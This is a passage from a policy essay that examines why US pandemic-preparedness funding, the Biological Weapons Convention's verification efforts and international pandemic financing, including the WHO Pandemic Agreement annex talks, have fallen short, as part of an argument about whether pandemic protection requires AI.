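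Congress did not provide the $65 billion. In December 2022, just before Republicans took over the House, Congress passed a $1.7 trillion spending law that included the PREVENT Pandemics Act, sponsored by Democrat Patty Murray and Republican Richard Burr. The act strengthened the collection of public health data, set up a pandemic office in the White House and created a pilot program to repay the student loans of infectious disease doctors. Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* reported that the act brought no major new funding for preparedness, though the wider spending law raised some ordinary budgets, including hospital preparedness. Tom Frieden, a former head of the CDC, was pleased that the parties had agreed on something but feared that Congress would now consider the job done. Zeke Emanuel of the University of Pennsylvania thought the law was setting the country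 up for another bad response.

Murray had a separate bill to provide $4.5 billion a year for public health infrastructure, but no Republican had cosponsored it. Members of both parties would vote for new powers and a new office, but they disagreed about money.

In September 2022, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) announced a first annual report on carrying out the plan and described progress on several of its goals. Agencies could begin some of the work without the $65.3 billion, but not the large trials and factories.

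### Why the money went

Republicans had little to do with the 2021 cuts. Democrats were using reconciliation, so they bargained with each other over the bill's total cost, which Manchin objected to. Once the total had to fall, preparedness competed for money with elder care, paid leave, community college and new Medicare benefits, all of which had supporters who would notice if those programs were cut.

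Preparedness had few such supporters. The journalist Eric Levitz, whom Common Dreams quotes, observed that the Americans who died of COVID-19 did not know in 2019 that the CDC's budget might decide whether they lived. The victims of the next virus would not be lobbying Congress either. But if Democrats dropped dental and hearing benefits for older people, they would hear from AARP, the large lobby that represents them. The reporter Lee Harris made the same point about AARP in *The American Prospect* in September 2021.

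Harris also found that support on the left was lukewarm. Twenty Democrats, including Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey, signed a letter asking for the full $30 billion. Bernie Sanders, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, did not sign. He had argued for preparedness in 2005, saying that Americans would forgive politicians for preparing against a catastrophe that never came. But he had to choose among several causes he had championed, and in this bill he was pressing for the Medicare benefits.

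The most active lobby was a new group called Guarding Against Pandemics, led by Gabe Bankman-Fried with money from his brother Sam, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Sam wanted to keep the subject out of party politics because he feared that Congress would deadlock over it if it was seen as partisan. Some experts hoped that a sum below 1% of the bill might slip through unnoticed. But Harris pointed out that when a bill has to fit under a ceiling, the first items cut are often small ones that no large group of voters is defending, however cost-effective they are. FTX collapsed in November 2022, a month before Congress passed the spending law, and the group lost its main source of money.

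The Republican objection mattered more in 2022. The administration was asking for about $10 billion to fight COVID-19 itself, and Republicans answered that earlier laws had already provided billions. This was a reasonable point to raise. A reporter had similarly asked Lander in 2021 how $5 billion could achieve the plan's goals when relief laws had spent far more than that on testing. Lander replied that producing more of the existing tests is different from developing one so cheap that everybody could use it at home every day. That is a good answer, but it is hard to get across when the public has just watched the government spend trillions.

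It also weakens the pessimist's most natural inference, that if Congress would not pay during a pandemic, it never will. The middle of a pandemic may be a poor time to ask for long-term money, because the emergency takes up attention and emergency spending gives opponents a reason to refuse. By contrast, the pandemic flu money of 2005 and 2006 came before any pandemic began.

Distrust over lockdowns and vaccine mandates helped to stop the renewal of the main preparedness law in later years, but it probably explains less about 2021. A poll by the progressive think tank Data for Progress in the summer of 2021 found that 71% of voters, including 60% of Republicans, wanted Congress to spend the $30 billion. Data for Progress worked with Guarding Against Pandemics, so it had an interest in the result, and people can favour something in a poll without caring much about it. Still, the public does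 not seem to have been set against the idea.

### How hard anyone pushed

The administration asked for preparedness money three times in 12 months, and a published plan supported the second and third requests. Because this was a real attempt to get funding, its failure is stronger evidence than years of low budgets.

But the push had limits. The White House halved its own first request, and Lander said he expected the $15 billion because talks with Congress were going on and he was "very optimistic". When only $3 billion remained for preparedness, The Hill asked the White House whether the money in the bill was adequate and got no response. There is no sign that the president made the money a condition of accepting the final bill. At every stage the funding was one line in a much larger package, so members of Congress could drop it without voting against pandemic preparedness. The $88.2 billion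 request came after Manchin had stopped the one bill that Democrats might have passed alone.

Some of the obstacles were particular to those two years, such as an evenly divided Senate in which one member could halve a bill. Others will return, because future victims will still be unable to organise and politicians will still get little credit for prevention. A defender of the necessity argument can fairly say that losing to other priorities every time has the same result as a ban. But nobody in these negotiations thought that preparedness was a bad idea or that the plan could not work. The plan needed to rank somewhat higher among the priorities, for a sum under half of 1% of the bill, and either a president who insisted or a stronger lobby might have achieved that. The episode is evidence that funding preparedness through politics is difficult, and it is the pessimist's best evidence from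 American politics, but it falls well short of showing that it is impossible.

### What became of the White House office

The White House plan had called for a "Mission Control" in the health department, with full-time staff, all of the plan's money and the authority to move it between projects. Lander had said that an operation of this size would not fit inside the White House. Congress still put its Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House to coordinate the agencies, and gave it no comparable fund to manage.

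The office did useful work for a while. A former leader of the office writes in Think Global Health that it coordinated the responses to bird flu, mpox and Marburg virus and mapped the government's investments in countermeasures so that officials could see what was missing. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* puts its staff at 15 at its 2024 peak. The former leader recalls more than 20, and Goodman reported about 20 in *Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office*.

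The office was down to six staff when President Trump returned to power in January 2025, and all of them had left by the end of June, though the law still required the office to exist. Gerald Parker, the administration's senior biosecurity official at the National Security Council, resigned in July. He had advised the Bipartisan Commission when it published its Apollo Program. A former official told NOTUS that turnover among the people responsible had delayed rules on research that could make germs more dangerous. The rules had been in the making for more than a year, past the deadlines in the president's order.

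In July 2026, during a very large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration sent one health official, Sara Brenner, to run the pandemic office. Former officials told NOTUS that she was capable but that one person was not nearly enough. On November 30 the administration made Brenner acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026), so the office may soon be empty again. A president could rebuild it by hiring people, without a new law.

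## The Biological Weapons Convention, its missing inspections and its small staff

International control of biological weapons requires agreement among nearly all the world's governments, which is harder to get than funding from a single legislature, on which American biodefense mainly depends. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans these weapons, came into force in 1975 and still has no inspectors, because a few governments have refused them. It also has only about four permanent staff, because most governments pay the treaty little attention. People who study catastrophic risk often cite the small staff to show how little the world spends on preventing engineered pandemics, but the refusal of inspectors is much better evidence that pandemic protection is unachievable without AI.

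### What the treaty bans

States that join the BWC promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. They also promise to destroy any they have, not to help anyone else obtain them, and to prevent such work on their territory. The BWC was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons, and 189 states now belong to it, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference. A separate treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, bans the use of biological weapons.

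Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the ban covers everything relevant unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The wording has lasted well because it doesn't list forbidden germs, so it also covers ones that nobody could have designed in 1972. But it makes cheating hard to prove, since an inspector who finds anthrax in a freezer still has to work out what it is for.

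A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may then investigate. The Council's five permanent members, which include the United States, Russia and China, can veto any investigation, so the procedure offers little protection against them. In 2022 Russia used it to accuse the United States over laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected Russia's proposed inquiry.

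Members are also supposed to send each other yearly reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. By early December 2025, 117 states had done so for that year, according to a later instalment of CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). That was a record for the sixth year in a row, but 72 members had sent nothing, and no international body checks the reports.

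### Why the negotiators left out inspections

In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, because talks on the two together were making no progress. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty existed. His advisers thought such weapons were unpredictable and added little for a country with nuclear ones. The Soviet Union had opposed foreign inspections on its territory throughout the Cold War, and British officials doubted that inspectors could reliably find a germ weapons programme.

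The negotiators chose a quick ban without inspections over years of arguing about inspections. Leaving them out seemed a small risk as long as the negotiators believed that armies had little use for these weapons.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972, became one of the three governments that look after its official texts, and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work went on at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that outwardly made medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, described large stocks of smallpox virus and factories that could make anthrax by the tonne. Smallpox, unlike anthrax, spreads easily from person to person and could have started a pandemic.

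In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the day of the leak.

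Western governments learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. By then the largest biological weapons programme in history had operated inside a member state for about 14 years, and the other members had been unable to show that it existed.

The secret Soviet weapons program proves that a determined government can cheat undetected under a treaty without inspections, but not that inspectors would have missed it. When American and British experts visited four Soviet institutes in January 1991, they found equipment that did not fit their hosts' peaceful explanations, though the defector Vladimir Pasechnik had told them where to look. Further visits followed under a 1992 agreement, but the arrangement broke down within a few years and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

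Inspectors did better in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They noticed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. But this took four years, and the inspectors relied on powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country and that no state would accept in an ordinary treaty.

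### What makes germs hard to inspect

Verification means checking that states keep a treaty, through declarations, inspections and other procedures. For nuclear and chemical weapons, inspectors do much of this by measuring how much of a material enters a plant and how much leaves. A shortfall suggests that somebody has diverted some of it.

This kind of accounting works badly for living organisms because, as CBW Events points out, they reproduce and die. A single bacterium that divides every half hour could in principle have about 280 trillion (2^48) descendants after a day. A facility that loses one small vial may therefore have lost enough to start a weapons programme, and a facility that has grown far too much can kill the surplus with steam before an inspector arrives. Inspectors also learn little from the equipment, because the same steel fermenters grow bacteria for vaccines, food and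 weapons, and the same freeze-dryers preserve them.

Inspectors can still look for things that don't fit the declared purpose, such as a vaccine plant that sells no vaccine, unusually high security, or machines for drying germs into particles small enough to inhale. They can also interview staff and compare purchase records with output. These checks can't give certainty, even with better funding. Guthrie notes that the amount of training a programme delivers rises roughly in proportion to its funding, but confidence that states are complying does not rise that way with spending on verification.

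Even weak inspections become more likely to expose a weapons programme the longer it lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors visit a randomly chosen tenth of declared sites each year and have an even chance of recognising a programme at a site they visit. A programme at a declared site then runs a 5% risk of discovery each year, and over 15 years the risk is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. Twice as many visits would raise the 15-year risk to about 79%. Whether those odds are high enough is a political question. Random visits would never reach a site that the state had not declared. To reach one, inspectors would need a tip from an intelligence service or a defector, and the right to act on it.

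### The protocol talks and the American rejection

In 1991 the BWC's members asked a group of government experts, later known as VEREX, to find out whether verification was technically possible. The group identified 21 possible measures, some of which required on-site inspectors. Its September 1993 report concluded that some of the measures would make the treaty more effective. In 1994 the members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. It began work in January 1995 and held 24 sessions over more than six years.

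By the spring of 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. States would have had to declare their biodefense programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new international organisation would have made short visits to a random selection of these sites to check the declarations. If one state accused another of cheating, the organisation could have investigated the suspected site or outbreak.

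On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told delegations that the United States would not accept the protocol's text, even if it were redrafted. He argued that the visits would not catch cheating, because a state could easily hide illegal work or present it as legal, and that they would put trade and defense secrets at risk. The administration also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls on sensitive equipment.

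European governments and other supporters of the protocol replied that nobody had promised certain detection, but that a state that had to declare its laboratories and admit visitors would run some risk of exposure and have to spend money and effort on hiding its work. They also pointed out that companies could protect trade secrets by covering equipment or keeping visitors out of certain rooms, and that chemical companies already accepted inspections on such terms. Critics also noticed that the American objections conflicted with each other. If the visits were too weak to detect weapons, this was partly because American negotiators had wanted them limited to protect the drug industry and the country's own biodefense work.

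The worry about defense secrets was real, however. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory made from commercially available parts. Officials said the work was defensive because it aimed to understand what an enemy might do. Inspectors who found such a project in another country would probably have taken it for a weapons program. A government that studies attacks in order to prevent them therefore has a reason to keep inspectors out even if it obeys the treaty.

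The protocol faced other obstacles besides American opposition. The Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, who was in Geneva for the last stages of the talks and now chairs the successor talks, recalled in 2024 that members had still disagreed widely on many basic issues. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen export controls, which Western states refused. The American rejection ended the talks, but they might have failed anyway.

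The protocol's failure is much stronger evidence for the pessimist than a small budget would be, because governments negotiated seriously for years, had a nearly complete text, and still failed for reasons that had little to do with money. But the failure did not show that inspections were unworkable, because nobody ever tried the system. According to Guthrie, no thorough technical study of BWC verification has appeared since VEREX reported in 1993. Genetic sequencing, which was slow and expensive then, has since made it much easier to trace a germ to the laboratory it came from.

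### The chemical weapons treaty

While the BWC's members were still studying inspections, many of the same governments agreed to them in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

| | Biological weapons treaty | Chemical weapons treaty |
|---|---|---|
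| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Member states | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | 4 agreed posts | about 500 |
| Yearly budget | about $2 million | about €82 million |
| Routine inspections | none | yes |

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had some advantages. Chemicals can be weighed, and the United States and Russia had tens of thousands of tonnes of weapons to destroy, so the inspectors had an obvious job from the start. The American chemical industry had helped work out the inspection rules and supported the treaty, whereas the main American drug industry association opposed routine visits under the biological protocol.

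Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention confirmed in 2023 that its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes. They were less able to find undeclared stocks. Syria joined in 2013, handed over a stockpile, and went on using chemical weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and the following year, according to the British government, its operatives used a nerve agent in Salisbury, England.

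The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments can agree to let inspectors into private factories and that firms can protect their secrets during a visit. It does not show how to tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant, so biological inspections would give less certainty for the same money.

### The Implementation Support Unit

After the talks collapsed in 2001, the BWC's members settled for yearly meetings on less divisive subjects, but they had no permanent staff to organise them. In 2006 they created the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a small office at the United Nations in Geneva with no power to carry out inspections. It prepares the meetings, collects the yearly reports on laboratories and outbreaks, encourages more states to join, and runs a database that matches offers of help with requests.

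The treaty's Implementation Support Unit (ISU) started with three staff, and the members agreed in 2022 to add a fourth. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025) lists five ISU officials and an intern who served at the annual meeting in December 2025, so donors may be paying for an extra post. The unit gets no money from the UN's own budget, and its mandate lapses unless each review conference, held roughly every five years, renews it (BWPP, *WG discussions on organizational, institutional and financial arrangements*, 2023). Some delegations have suggested making it permanent.

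The best-known description of the treaty's small budget comes from *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. Ord wrote that the body responsible for the prohibition of biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. In a note, he used the company's accounts to estimate the yearly cost of running a restaurant at about $2.8 million.

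The BWC still costs a little over half as much as a McDonald's. In August 2025 the ISU estimated that a new working group would cost about $600,000 a year, which Guthrie put at roughly 30% of the treaty's current budget. That implies a total of about $2 million, which covers meetings as well as the ISU. General inflation alone would have raised the cost of Ord's restaurant to about $3.6 million by then. Most of the increase in the BWC's budget since 2020 has only kept up with prices.

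Ord's comparison is a fair measure of how much attention governments give the treaty, but a less useful one of what they spend on preventing biological weapons. Most of that work happens in intelligence agencies, police forces, export control offices and national laboratories.

Even this budget has been hard to collect, because many members pay their share late. By early 2017 members owed the BWC almost $190,000, according to Arms Control Law's *CWC 20th anniversary* (2017). UN rules did not allow the ISU to renew contracts or hold meetings unless the money was already in hand, and the treaty had no reserve. That March, Russia, the United States and Britain, the three governments that look after the treaty, wrote jointly to warn all members that staff contracts might end in April and that the annual meeting might not take place. Enough money then came in to extend the contracts to the end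 of the year, according to The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament*.

In December 2018 the members set up a fund of voluntary contributions to cover expenses until late payments arrive (Arms Control Association's *BWC Meeting Stumbles Over Money, Politics*). BWPP noted that the finances had improved by 2023, partly because of this fund and partly because more states were paying on time. Delegates still complained about late payments in December 2024, but nobody was threatening to close the office. The members had found a workable remedy, with three rival powers cooperating, and the sum involved was less than the price of many houses.

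The ISU also relies on gifts for most of what it does beyond running meetings. Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Britain and the European Union (EU) paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend the session of August 2026. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* records a grant of 4.5 million Canadian dollars for work in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific between 2026 and 2029. Spread over three years, the grant is worth more than half the treaty's regular budget each year. Gifts are useful, but donors choose what to support, and the ISU can't plan around money that may stop.

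### The working group of 2022 to 2026

The 2022 review conference put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. It created a working group, open to all members, to propose ways of strengthening the treaty. The group also had to design one system for advice on new science and another for helping countries use biology peacefully. It met for 15 days a year and could adopt its report only by consensus, meaning that no state actively objected.

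The members hoped to finish in 2025, the treaty's fiftieth year, but two countries in particular held them up. In December 2024 Russia blocked a plan to adopt the two systems early at a special conference, by relying on a reading of the group's mandate that the great majority of members did not share. Russia has also raised procedural objections that kept the treaty's annual meetings from discussing substantive issues. The December 2025 meeting ended on its first day, after members failed to agree even on a programme of work. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia's position, according to CBW Events.

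Iran's objections have been more about content. Members of the treaty promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and Iran and some other members argue that sanctions and export controls break this promise. Exporting countries answer that the same equipment can be used to make weapons. Iran wants the group to give equal weight to all parts of its work, so that it does not make progress on verification while neglecting trade.

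The United States has changed its position more than once. In December 2024, under President Biden, it proposed an organisation that would visit biodefense sites and the highest-security laboratories, at about half the cost of the OPCW. When another country's delegation suggested making the visits voluntary, the Americans said they would not be (CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024)). Under President Trump, the US delegation withdrew support from a set of biosecurity guidelines that it had championed in 2022. In August 2026 it questioned references to legally binding verification and objected to letting the treaty accept money from donors that are not member states, such as the EU. The Netherlands warned that it would probably not contribute if the EU could not.

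Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would pioneer an AI system for verifying the ban, one "that everyone can trust". Guthrie wondered whether such a system would need secret national information for its training, and whether governments would trust conclusions that nobody could trace. Software could help compare thousands of pages of declarations with trade and research records. But better analysis would not address Russia's reasons for keeping foreign experts out of its military laboratories, and an AI system would need the same access that those experts have been refused.

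In December 2025 the delegates spent five days on a 29-page draft and reached page 21, leaving disputed paragraphs for later. By the end of that session they had provisionally agreed on about half the text. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported that the figure was 90.6% by the second day of the August 2026 session. That figure overstates how close they were to success, because states may withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails, and the unsettled parts included sanctions, the powers of the annual meeting, and how far the new bodies would have to work by consensus. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

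The final session opened on December 7, 2026 and was due to close on December 11. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week so that the 2027 review conference could act on it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

If the report is adopted, the treaty will still have no inspectors. The draft would set up another working group, which would meet for 20 days a year to discuss what verification should involve. Guthrie expects real negotiations to begin after the 2032 review conference at the earliest. Delegates in Geneva estimated that even if talks on a new legal agreement began immediately, any new organisation would be at least a decade away.

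### Whether this route is closed

Someone making the necessity argument can reasonably point to that timetable. If small groups may be able to engineer a pandemic within a few years, inspectors who arrive in the late 2030s will come too late. The consensus rule makes this worse, because a government that wants to cheat can help block the system that would catch it, and no increase in the treaty's budget would change that.

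But the obstacle depends on particular governments, and they change. The United States rejected compulsory visits in 2001, proposed them in 2024, and has since moved away from them again. The consensus rule also has some flexibility. In December 2025, at Canada's suggestion, Meyer began dropping any amendment that only one delegation supported, and fewer paragraphs got stuck. Some individual delegates have started to wonder whether a different forum might do more to control biological weapons. Guthrie thinks the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be the obvious choice, because it would cover investigations of alleged attacks.

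States that want inspections could also go ahead without the rest. Willing governments did this with landmines in 1997, when they negotiated a ban without the United States, Russia or China. An inspection treaty without Russia would leave out the country with the worst record, but its members could train inspectors, test methods and learn how much confidence visits give. Nobody has yet seriously attempted this for biological weapons.

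The smaller improvements are easily affordable. The measures in the present draft would need roughly two to three times the current budget, according to CBW Events. Even $6 million a year would average only about $32,000 per member. The ISU's shortage of money is therefore clearly due to neglect, and a few rich countries could end it immediately if the others agreed to take the money.

Biological weapons have not become widespread over the past half century, although many commentators feared they would. Guthrie gives the BWC a major part of the credit, a point that critics of the treaty's weakness tend to leave out. His claim is hard to test. Armies may have avoided germs because they are slow, unpredictable and dangerous to their own side, and Nixon gave up American biological weapons without any treaty. Some states may also be cheating unnoticed. The American State Department has concluded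 in recent years that Russia and North Korea, both members, have offensive programmes.

Still, a ban gives governments without biological weapons a reason not to develop them, and makes it harder for officials who want them to recruit scientists and ask for money openly. The Soviet Union had to hide its programme even from many of its own people. So the treaty has some value even without inspectors, and pessimists who call it a complete failure overlook the majority of countries, which have no biological weapons.

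### Small groups and accidents

Inspections would protect mainly against governments, because a state programme needs buildings, budgets and many years, which give inspectors repeated chances to notice it. In the invented example above, a programme at a declared site had a 54% chance of being discovered over 15 years. A group that needed only six months at such a site would have about a 2.5% chance of being discovered, and a group working in a rented building would have none. This matters for the necessity argument because the danger that Amodei and others describe comes largely from individuals or small groups to whom AI would give skills they now lack.

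Past cases also suggest that treaty inspections would miss some attackers. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, from premises that no treaty inspector would have had on a list. The attempt failed because the cult had used a harmless strain. The FBI concluded that the American anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's own biodefense laboratory, who died before any trial. That laboratory was legal, and an inspector would have found its anthrax where the government said it was.

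The BWC applies most directly to small groups through each member's duty to prevent biological weapons work on its territory. In practice this means criminal laws, secure storage of dangerous germs, controls on equipment, and checks such as the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. This work is slow, but a government can do all of it without international agreement, so no other member can veto it. Some members have not done it, often because their parliaments are busy or they can't pay for enforcement, and the Canadian grant is meant to help them.

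Accidents in peaceful laboratories fall mostly outside the treaty. In 2003 and 2004 the SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, and in Beijing it spread to other people and killed one, though nobody had broken the BWC. Visits to high-security laboratories, like those the United States proposed in 2024, might reveal poor safety practices, but visitors looking for weapons would need different training to judge airflow and waste treatment. The ban does prevent accidents in weapons plants when states obey it, and Soviet compliance would have prevented the one at Sverdlovsk.

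## International pandemic financing and the WHO Pandemic Agreement

Inspections would do little against a small group or a laboratory accident. Once a germ from either is spreading, people depend on early detection, tests, treatments and vaccines, and the outbreak may begin in a country that can't afford them. Rich countries would also protect themselves by helping to pay for these measures. Expert panels have told governments several times how much that would cost, and governments have paid a small fraction of it.

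### What the panels asked for

After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, the US National Academy of Medicine launched a commission to estimate the cost of preventing pandemics. COVID-19 pushed later estimates much higher. The Group of Twenty (G20) large economies convened a panel on pandemic financing in 2021, and the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank made their own estimate for the 2022 G20 summit. *Closing the Deal* (Von Agris, Brown and colleagues, 2026) lists the figures from 2021 onward. It comes from REPPARE, a research group at the University of Leeds that thinks these figures are far too high.

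| Year | Who made the estimate | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | National Academy of Medicine's commission | $4.5 billion |
| 2021 | G20 panel | at least $34 billion in extra public money |
| 2022 | WHO and World Bank | $31.1 billion, including about $10.5 billion in new foreign aid |
| 2025 | G20 panel | $15 billion for regional and global threats, plus 0.1 to 0.2% of each country's GDP and 0.5 to 1% of rich countries' defense budgets |

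Only part of the money would cross borders. The Independent Panel, which WHO set up during COVID-19 under former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, estimates that the world needs an extra $10 billion to $15 billion a year in international funding. Its *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* (2025) adds that an emergency would require $50 billion to $100 billion at short notice.

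The G20 panel's 2025 request is much larger than its first one. The domestic part alone comes to between $110 billion and $220 billion a year, or 0.1% to 0.2% of world output, which is about $110 trillion. The size of governments' underinvestment therefore depends a good deal on which of the two estimates is used.

### What governments paid

The main new source of international money is the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has run since 2022. It gives poorer countries grants for disease surveillance, laboratories and the staff to run them. By the end of 2024, donors had put in about $2 billion, including $700 million from the United States, according to the Independent Panel. The fund awarded $855 million to 47 projects in 2023 and 2024, and reported that these had attracted another $6.1 billion. Governments and development banks might have spent some of that $6.1 billion anyway.

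The Pandemic Fund's next target was $2 billion over two years. By May 2025 donors had pledged half of it, but $667 million of the pledges came from the United States, which was by then withdrawing from most global health work. Without the American share, the pledges covered a sixth of the target. Even if the fund met its full target of $1 billion a year, it would supply at most a tenth of the international money that the Independent Panel thinks necessary.

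Health aid as a whole was falling at the same time. In July 2025, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated that health aid would drop by 21% that year, from about $50 billion to $39 billion, mostly because of American cuts. France, Germany and Britain also reduced their aid budgets or announced that they would. The Independent Panel cites an estimate that losing the money from USAID, the American aid agency, would cost eight countries about 3% of their national income.

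Donors give money faster when they are frightened. The fund that bought COVID-19 vaccines for poorer countries through COVAX raised $12 billion between June 2020 and December 2023, according to von Agris and colleagues. That is six times what the Pandemic Fund had raised by the end of 2024. WHO's contingency fund, which pays for the first days of an outbreak response, spent $55.5 million in 2024 but took in $22 million. The cycle of panic and neglect looks sharper in international financing than in American budgets, where part of each increase lasted.

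The G20's leaders endorsed the estimates of need in 2022, but this didn't commit any government to paying a share. Contributions to the Pandemic Fund are voluntary, so each government can hope that others will pay. The Independent Panel favours a formula under which every country contributes according to its means. Governments already pay compulsory dues to WHO on roughly that basis, and in May 2025 they agreed to raise those dues by 20%, even though the largest contributor was leaving. They have not tried a similar formula for pandemic preparedness. The Pandemic Fund's troubles are good evidence that voluntary giving doesn't work between pandemics, but much weaker evidence that compulsory contributions would fail too.

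### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

On May 20, 2025, the World Health Assembly, WHO's yearly meeting of members, adopted what WHO calls the world's first Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty. Under its best-known clauses, drug companies would donate at least 10% of their vaccines, tests and treatments in a pandemic and reserve another 10% for WHO to buy at cost, according to *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026). The clauses would also apply in smaller emergencies of international concern. Supporters want to avoid a repeat of COVID-19, when poorer countries quickly shared virus samples and then waited longest for vaccines.

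The agreement is not in force. Governments can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which the World Health Assembly left for later. The annex has to settle how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and what they get in return from the companies that use them. Talks began in July 2025, and in May 2026 the Assembly extended them by a year.

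Poorer countries have bargaining power because new germs often appear on their territory. The African countries propose a "federated model", in which national and regional institutions keep the samples and raw data. Before using these, a company would have to sign a contract with WHO promising a share of its products. Another 33 mostly developing countries, including China, India and Brazil, also want enforceable contracts. Both groups also want companies to pay a subscription, share their technology and license other manufacturers. These governments remember how little goodwill achieved in 2021. Pakistan's delegate, speaking for the Eastern Mediterranean region, said that voluntary contributions could not replace the link between access and benefits (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

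The European Union (EU), where several of the largest vaccine makers are based, proposes a "hybrid model" that would keep existing laboratories and open databases and connect them through common rules. It and other industrialised countries argue that heavy obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow the work, burden small companies and tempt users to bypass the system. The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, complained in September 2026 that ideology was holding up the whole agreement.

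Buder (2026) compares the two plans in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* and finds that both include a WHO network of laboratories, legally binding contracts, and an identifier that links each sample to its genetic sequence. They differ most over who may see the sequences and when a company's obligations begin. A company can start designing an mRNA vaccine from a sequence alone, so a country has little left to bargain with once anyone can download the sequence it shared. But if cases double every five days, a contract dispute that delays a vaccine by a week means about 2.6 times as many cases when the vaccine arrives.

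Governments have settled a dispute like this before. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because it expected no affordable vaccine in return. It took WHO's members until 2011 to agree on a system in which manufacturers sign contracts to supply part of their output, and that system covers only pandemic flu.

The talks are continuing, but slowly. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that the September round was calm and produced some convergence but no consensus. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who had led the last stage of negotiations on the agreement itself, joined as a new co-chair in November (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The November round ended on the 13th without a deal, and governments repeated their promise to finish by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member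 States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). They could call a special Assembly sooner, but Buder found that negotiators thought this unlikely. A late deal would be consistent with earlier negotiations. The Independent Panel, in *It’s time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026), recalled that members worked until the last hour on both the agreement and, a year earlier, the amendments to the health regulations.

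WHO's constitution lets the Assembly adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote, so one government can't block the annex the way Russia has blocked progress on biological weapons. A vote would achieve little, though, if the countries with the drug companies then stayed out. The United States, which has many of these companies, has already left WHO. So the agreement may well come into force but cover only part of the world's vaccine production.

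### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

In mid-May 2026 health officials recognised an Ebola outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. By December 2 the country had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Only the West African epidemic killed more people. Xinhua's *Ebola cases surpass 12,000 in DR Congo as outbreak remains acute* (2026) gave 12,021 cases for November 24, so the count was still rising by more than 60 a day.

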